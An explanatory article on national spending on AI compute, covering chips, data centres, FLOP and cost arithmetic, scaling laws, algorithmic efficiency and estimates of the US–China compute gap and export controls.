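# National investment in AI compute and the pace of frontier AI development

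## What AI compute is and why governments pay for it

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to research, train and run artificial intelligence models. The term can mean a stock of machines (how many chips a company or country has) or an amount of work (how many calculations went into one model). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. It estimates worldwide spending on data centres, by companies and governments together, at almost $1 trillion. Governments pay for compute because they expect AI to matter for economic growth and war, and because few want to depend on another country for it.

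### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games. Operators pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, a standard rack from the American chip designer Nvidia holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. An ordinary data centre rack draws about a tenth of that. Fans cannot remove so much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers.

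A cluster is a group of racks joined by fast network links so that they can work on a single job. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A data centre is the site that houses the cluster. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they run specialised AI hardware, share an owner or operator, and are close together (within about 10 kilometres, as a rule of thumb).

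These sites have grown fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and required 300 megawatts of power. By November 2026, its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment alone, and an Amazon site in Indiana that serves the developer Anthropic had more than 1,000.

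Electricity therefore limits where compute can go. In its guide, Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of power generation in the United States, 2.5 percent in China, 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. A middle-sized country can host a few giant sites but would struggle to host an industry on the American scale.

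Much of what outsiders know about AI compute comes from Epoch AI, which bases its estimates on satellite images, building permits, company filings and customs records. The estimates are careful, but some have wide error ranges, and there are few independent counts to check them against.

### Counting compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Calculating 2.5 × 1.5 + 1 takes two. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data charted in December 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading models, so larger runs may well exist.

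Chips differ in speed, and a bare count of them means little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that became the industry's yardstick. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* the rule is to take the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second on paper and divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A chip with a rating of 3,958 trillion counts as two. (Some estimates use a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, in the same way.)

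Converting power into computing capacity matters most when comparing sites in different countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a site in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei runs its own chips on 170 megawatts. The site provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or some 480 per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 per megawatt at Colossus 2. Comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate the Chinese site's relative capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

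H100-equivalents have a weakness of their own, which is that they measure speed on paper. The H800, a version of the H100 common among Chinese developers, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips, so it does less useful work while counting as a full equivalent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this when they turn FLOP into money. Their formula is:

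cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. One estimate is 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. At 25 percent utilisation, an H800 does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $2.2 million.

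The same arithmetic gives the time a computation takes. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about a million H100-equivalents. Running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, it could do GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in five and a half days. At a quarter of that speed, it would need about three weeks.

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, as opposed to wages or electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of server power typically has a capital cost of $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost, with the capital spread over its useful life, at $8.5 billion. The model's inputs imply that electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that. The chips a government buys age quickly, and their useful life has a much larger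 effect than electricity on the yearly cost, which is about $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

### What developers do with compute

AI developers use compute for research experiments, training and inference. In research experiments, staff test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Training then sets a model's parameters, the numerical values that it adjusts as it learns from data. Inference is running a finished model for its users. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest for inference for around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

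The final training run for a released model accounts for the smaller part of research and development spending. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
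| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of dollars spent. Measured in FLOP, the final runs' share would probably be somewhat larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12 percent if the company's video models are excluded. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on finding out what to build.

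After training a model, a developer can keep the parameters private and sell access, as most leading American laboratories do, or publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its parameters, also called weights. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive, though running it well takes better hardware. Publication is hard to reverse, and the abilities it spreads are no longer trivial. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human input.

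The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached by a given date. One measure of it is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-6 Astra held the record of 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and the frontier on that scale rose to 174.

### The developers and their suppliers

Five American laboratories have the most compute among frontier developers. Epoch AI gives these central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

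- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind, 1.58 million
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs, 1 million
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million

The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could lie anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, which build data centres and sell computing time. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The same chips can appear as capital expenditure in Microsoft's accounts and as a rental bill in OpenAI's, so adding the two figures counts them twice. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter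 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The main Chinese AI developers have different origins. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that bought GPUs to model financial markets. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes an interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, recalled going from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, began as start-ups. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, the most popular family of open-weight models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is spending billions on AI, and *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) reports analysts' view that some of it could go to second-tier domestic chipmakers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much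 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Nvidia supplies most of the American laboratories with chips and once held 90 percent or more of the Chinese market. In October 2022 the US government began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic substitute, took roughly a fifth of Chinese AI chip sales in 2025, according to market data that Chan (2026) presented to a US House of Representatives committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output of AI compute in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview quoted by TIME that his company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

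### Why governments pay

Economic growth is the most plainly stated reason in Chinese official documents. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to bring the country's "AI industry competitiveness" to a "world-leading level" by 2030, as quoted in Futurism. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. A later programme, "AI Plus", has the same purpose. If Chan is right, Beijing has as much reason to pay for chips to run good models across the country as to pay for chips to train the best model.

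American officials talk more about security. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, warned that the country risked "squandering" its lead unless it deployed AI faster to strengthen national security. An early executive order of the second Trump administration set a goal "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Foreign Affairs (2025) cites both as signs of a consensus in Washington. This dominance covers both markets and weapons, which are hard to separate because the same chips serve both. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. China's armed forces and security agencies have also long wanted AI for attack and defence.

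Governments also pay for compute because they fear depending on foreign technology, a fear that export controls have sharpened. In the latest five-year plan, China's leaders call for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American-led controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and traces its urgency to two rounds of American restrictions, the first of which cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer. The fear has some basis, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. The American government has a milder version of the same worry. In its AI Action Plan, the White House recognised that a shortage of good American open-weight models leaves developers around the world to build on Chinese ones.

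### A large advantage and a short lead

Investment in compute has not settled the AI contest between the United States and China, because other factors also matter. Leading American developers have about ten times the compute of their Chinese rivals, but Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts their lead at only six to nine months.

A rough calculation shows why that is surprising. Epoch AI's guide to data centres puts the growth of compute for training frontier models at about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs log 10 ÷ log 5, or 1.4 years, before it can do the training run that the leader can do today. At the slower growth of 4.3-fold a year that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010, it needs about 1.6 years. Based on compute alone, Chinese models should therefore lag by 17 to 19 months, two to three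 times the lag Wang sees. The calculation is crude because it assumes that both sides' compute grows equally fast and that both devote the same share of it to training.

Part of the answer may be that a country's total compute covers research and deployment as well as training. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats the American advantage as mainly one of total capacity, which leaves China able to train competitive models. Chan suspects a combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

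If a leader uses nine-tenths of its research compute to find out what works, a follower that can learn this from published papers, rumour or the leader's own models may need much less. Such a follower should devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the spending figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's share is apparently larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to it. With three companies and wide error bars, they drew no firm conclusion.

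## How spending on compute turns into faster progress

Governments and companies that buy compute to speed up AI rely on four claims: money buys chips, chips supply compute, compute produces capability, and capability gives its owner a lasting lead. Spending adds chips and compute only as fast as factories, builders and power grids allow. More compute makes better models, but so do better methods, which rivals can learn. The least certain claim is that a lead in capability lasts.

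### From money to working chips

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49), which is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from spending more money and the rest from better chips.

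Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A government that bought chips before the jump got about half as much compute for its money as one that bought after.

A chip also does nothing until someone installs it and connects it to power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The gap between chips sold and chips running is large because sales are growing so fast that many of the chips were only a few months old.

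### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into its training. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues published the standard version in 2022, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take it as their starting point:

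L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. A developer that enlarges only the model soon sees little improvement, because the data term stays the same.

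Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations for predicting and about four more for calculating how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a developer splits its compute C optimally between parameters and data, the formula implies that the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls in proportion to C^(−k), where k = αβ/(α + β). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured k of 0.093 and cites 0.154 from Hoffmann's team. With ten times the compute, the removable loss falls by 19 percent on the lower figure and 30 percent on the higher. Each further cut of the same proportion requires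 another tenfold increase in compute, which is why developers increase their training runs by multiples.

Loss is only an indirect measure of useful ability, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses test scores instead. It compares the training compute of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, and compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

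The size of a single training run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 before it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's emphasis on post-training a smaller model. Post-training follows pre-training, the initial learning from bulk text, and may consist of rewarding the model for correct solutions to problems. Models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024, and since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models not trained to reason this way had gained 6 points a year. Post-training also takes compute, so compute and capability are still linked.

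### Effective compute

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. To account for this, researchers multiply physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date and call the product effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute doubles even if physical compute stays the same.

Ho and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of the gain. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and let parameters and data become more productive each year:

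N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is the reference year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3).

On this trend, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth (again on a logarithmic scale). For more recent years, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives what it calls a conservative estimate of tenfold growth a year in effective compute, from hardware, spending and algorithms together.

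Ho and colleagues noted that nobody had directly observed a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, and warned that some inventions might help only large models.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind that number. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in almost all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for the improvements they could not test, the total reduction at small scale was still less than a factor of 100.

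They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. At the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimate that switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data, which developers learned from Hoffmann's scaling law, reduces it by another factor of 3.7. All other improvements contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total reduction of about 3,360-fold, and the switch and the rebalancing account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

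Efficiency gains may depend partly on how much compute a developer has. By one estimate, large developers got thousands-fold gains from published ideas, while a developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have got only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over ten years. If so, a shortage of chips would also slow the growth of efficiency. The estimate is uncertain because the LSTM experiments behind it stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

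Ho suspects that better data explain much of what Gundlach and colleagues could not. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training data and public model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. At that size, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They found the two gains mostly independent, which would imply a combined gain of about 44-fold, but when they measured both together in a separate test, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of design work may have been to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a small test cannot show.

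In another small-scale measurement, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) calculated a gain of 1.6-fold a year from the records of a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on fixed data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold a year after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

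Estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match a capability level falls after another developer has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a separate trend for each capability level. The weighted average of these trends is about a 60-fold reduction in compute per year, though the median is only 16-fold.

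| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, newer data and designs | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the budgets of each year, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models to a fixed score | 3× |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) |
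| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 60× |

The low figures leave out post-training and any gains that appear only in large models. The high figures are closer to what a follower wants to know, but they depend on a handful of models. Ho illustrates how this can mislead with GPT-5, which matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that would mean a 5¹²-fold gain a year.

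### Experiments and researchers

Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments because small tests can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 and became valuable only when models were much larger. A developer without the compute for large tests may therefore discard good ideas and keep bad ones.

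Researchers disagree about how far talent can make up for this. On one side is the argument that skilled people choose better experiments, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. On the other is the argument that somebody eventually has to try the idea at full size. Economists put the question in terms of a production function:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

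F is research effort, K is research compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether more researchers can make up for a lack of compute. They can if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute increases research effort by less and less, up to a ceiling. If it is zero, compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions.

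*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms bought much more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58 when K is simply the amount of compute, which means researchers and chips can easily replace each other.

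Whitfill and Wu then replaced K with the number of experiments a firm could run near the frontier, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive relative to people because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. On this measure, σ is −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

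The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024.

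Whether plain compute or frontier experiments is the right measure matters a great deal to a country with many good researchers and few chips. If it is plain compute, the country can make up for part of the shortage by hiring more researchers. If it is frontier experiments, its researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. The country could still run as many experiments as a richer rival by using smaller models, but the results may not hold for frontier models.

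### Who gains from greater efficiency

Suppose that everyone learns of an efficiency gain at once. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what follows with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts the money a developer invests, i, into operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

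Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach a new capability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the others catch up to that capability, the large investor has reached a more advanced one, so it keeps its lead.

Several things can change this outcome. If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader stops improving and the others catch up, as happened with handwritten digit recognition. But leaders also tend to increase their budgets faster than everyone else and to keep their best methods secret, which helps them stay ahead. When the goal is to beat an opponent, even a small lead can matter a lot.

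Mertens and colleagues found the access effect in data from major developers, where the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a low score, fell 50-fold in about two years. They also found that some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. This efficiency helped mainly with smaller models below the frontier, while compute helped most at the frontier.

The access effect could explain much of the short Chinese lag. Fivefold annual growth in compute alone implied a 17-month lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If efficiency also improves by a factor of x a year for both, the lag of t years satisfies (5x)^t = 10. The lag falls to 13 months if x is 1.6, 10 months if x is 3, and 7 months if x is 10. Only the 7-month lag is within the six to nine months that Dan Wang sees.

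The calculation assumes that the follower learns every method immediately and gains as much from it as the leader does. Both assumptions favor the follower, which gains less from each method if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. The calculation also leaves out what the follower can learn from the leader's finished models, which understates the follower's progress.

A leader could pull away from its rivals if its models sped up its own research enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, and rising. As long as the gain stays below 15 percent, a leader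 still needs more chips and people to keep up its pace, and its lead is unlikely to grow without limit on its own.

### Limits on growth

Frontier laboratories have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five laboratories with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15 percent. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, and systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements.

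Frontier AI companies are running out of room to grow faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates, they will hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its capital expenditure on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

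AI chips are already in short supply, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Part of any new spending therefore goes on higher prices or takes chips from other buyers. Factories cannot quickly make more because an AI chip needs more than a processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the processor), not by the supply of processors.

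Buildings and power take longer still. A data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, so compute that a government funds today may not be used to train a model until 2028 or later. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model how such delays interact within a country. Chips, electricity, cooling water and skilled staff each take a different time to obtain, so a country with plenty of chips can grow for a while and then stall for lack of power. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it cannot predict when a given country will stall.

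Developers have also gained compute by training for longer, but this too has a limit. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they could last a full year by around 2029. Few developers would want to train for longer than that, because better chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

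## How much AI compute each country has

The United States has between 5 and 14 times as much AI compute as China. The range is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because analysts count different things: the chips in a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its developers use. These measures can assign the same chip to different countries. For example, Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean cloud company, spent $4.6 billion or more on Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. A chip that Megaspeed rents to a Chinese firm from one of its data centres in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by owner and Chinese by user.

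### Location, ownership and use

Location matters for control because a government can inspect or shut down machines on its own soil. Ownership shows who paid for the chips and who decides which customers can use them. Counting by use is most relevant to the pace of frontier research, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the United States had about 11 times as much AI compute as China when counted by where the chips are, but only about 8 times as much when counted by who uses them. The ratios differ because Chinese companies use chips in other countries. If China has one unit of compute at home and American users have 11, a ratio of 8 means Chinese users have about 0.4 units abroad. The amount abroad is larger if American developers also use chips in third countries.

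Pilz and Khan also compared the top five developers in each country and found that the American five had about 10 times as much compute as the Chinese five, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 times. The five largest American laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 10 to 1, the top five Chinese developers would together have had about 600,000 (340,000 to 1 million across the interval), roughly as much as xAI alone. ByteDance and DeepSeek must each have had less than that combined total.

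China looks weakest when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71 percent. It also estimates that the Chinese share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies.

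### Following chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI used trade records to estimate where the world's AI compute is located. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs data on shipments from there show where most of the world's supply goes. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes for itself. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

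The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is little more than half as fast as the world average.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters in each country | 5 to 1 |
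| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | Compute delivered to each country | 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Compute in each country | 11 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Compute that companies own (five American firms, all Chinese firms) | 14 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Compute that each country's developers use | 8 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Top five developers in each country | 10 to 1 |

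Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute, counted by where the chips are located, range from 5 to 1 up to 11 to 1. Timing probably explains some of this range, since the lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of GPU clusters, which put China's share at 15 percent, and the American share of new chips has grown since. Coverage also matters, because a survey of clusters misses sites that nobody has reported, and customs records can miss chips that smugglers move elsewhere after their declared arrival. Parrack, writing in October 2026, used a ratio of 9 to 1. An American advantage of roughly tenfold is a fair working figure.

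### The claim that China leads

According to a Chinese academy, China has 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States has 31 percent. These shares cannot be reconciled with the estimates above, but China's official total can. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the country had 788 exaFLOPS by June 2025, or 788 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. An H100 does about 989 × 10¹² such operations per second (half its 8-bit rate), so the official total equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The market researcher IDC projected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China's legal imports and domestic production.

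The disagreement is therefore about the rest of the world. If 800,000 H100-equivalents were 39 percent of the total, the world would have had about 2 million in mid-2025 and the United States about 630,000. OpenAI alone used almost three times that US figure by the end of the year. The academy's shares therefore do not fit 2025 unless the count leaves out most American AI chips.

The choice of arithmetic may partly explain the difference. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese programme, "East Data, West Compute", with a national target of 300 exaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic for 2025. AI chips get most of their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a 32-bit count understates modern AI clusters relative to older machines. China also has many public computing centres that officials can easily count, whereas most American clusters belong to private companies. Either factor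 would move the shares towards the academy's figures.

### What China can buy legally

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates Chinese imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

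Chinese buyers of the H20 paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia B300 costs roughly $40,000 and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, or $16,000 per H100-equivalent. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but well suited to running trained models, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* cites evidence that it helped Chinese developers build reasoning models. A count based on arithmetic speed therefore understates the H20's value to these buyers.

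The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced rules that, according to an estimate quoted by TIME, could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's faster H200 chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so buying all of them would add almost half to the compute China had at the end of 2025.

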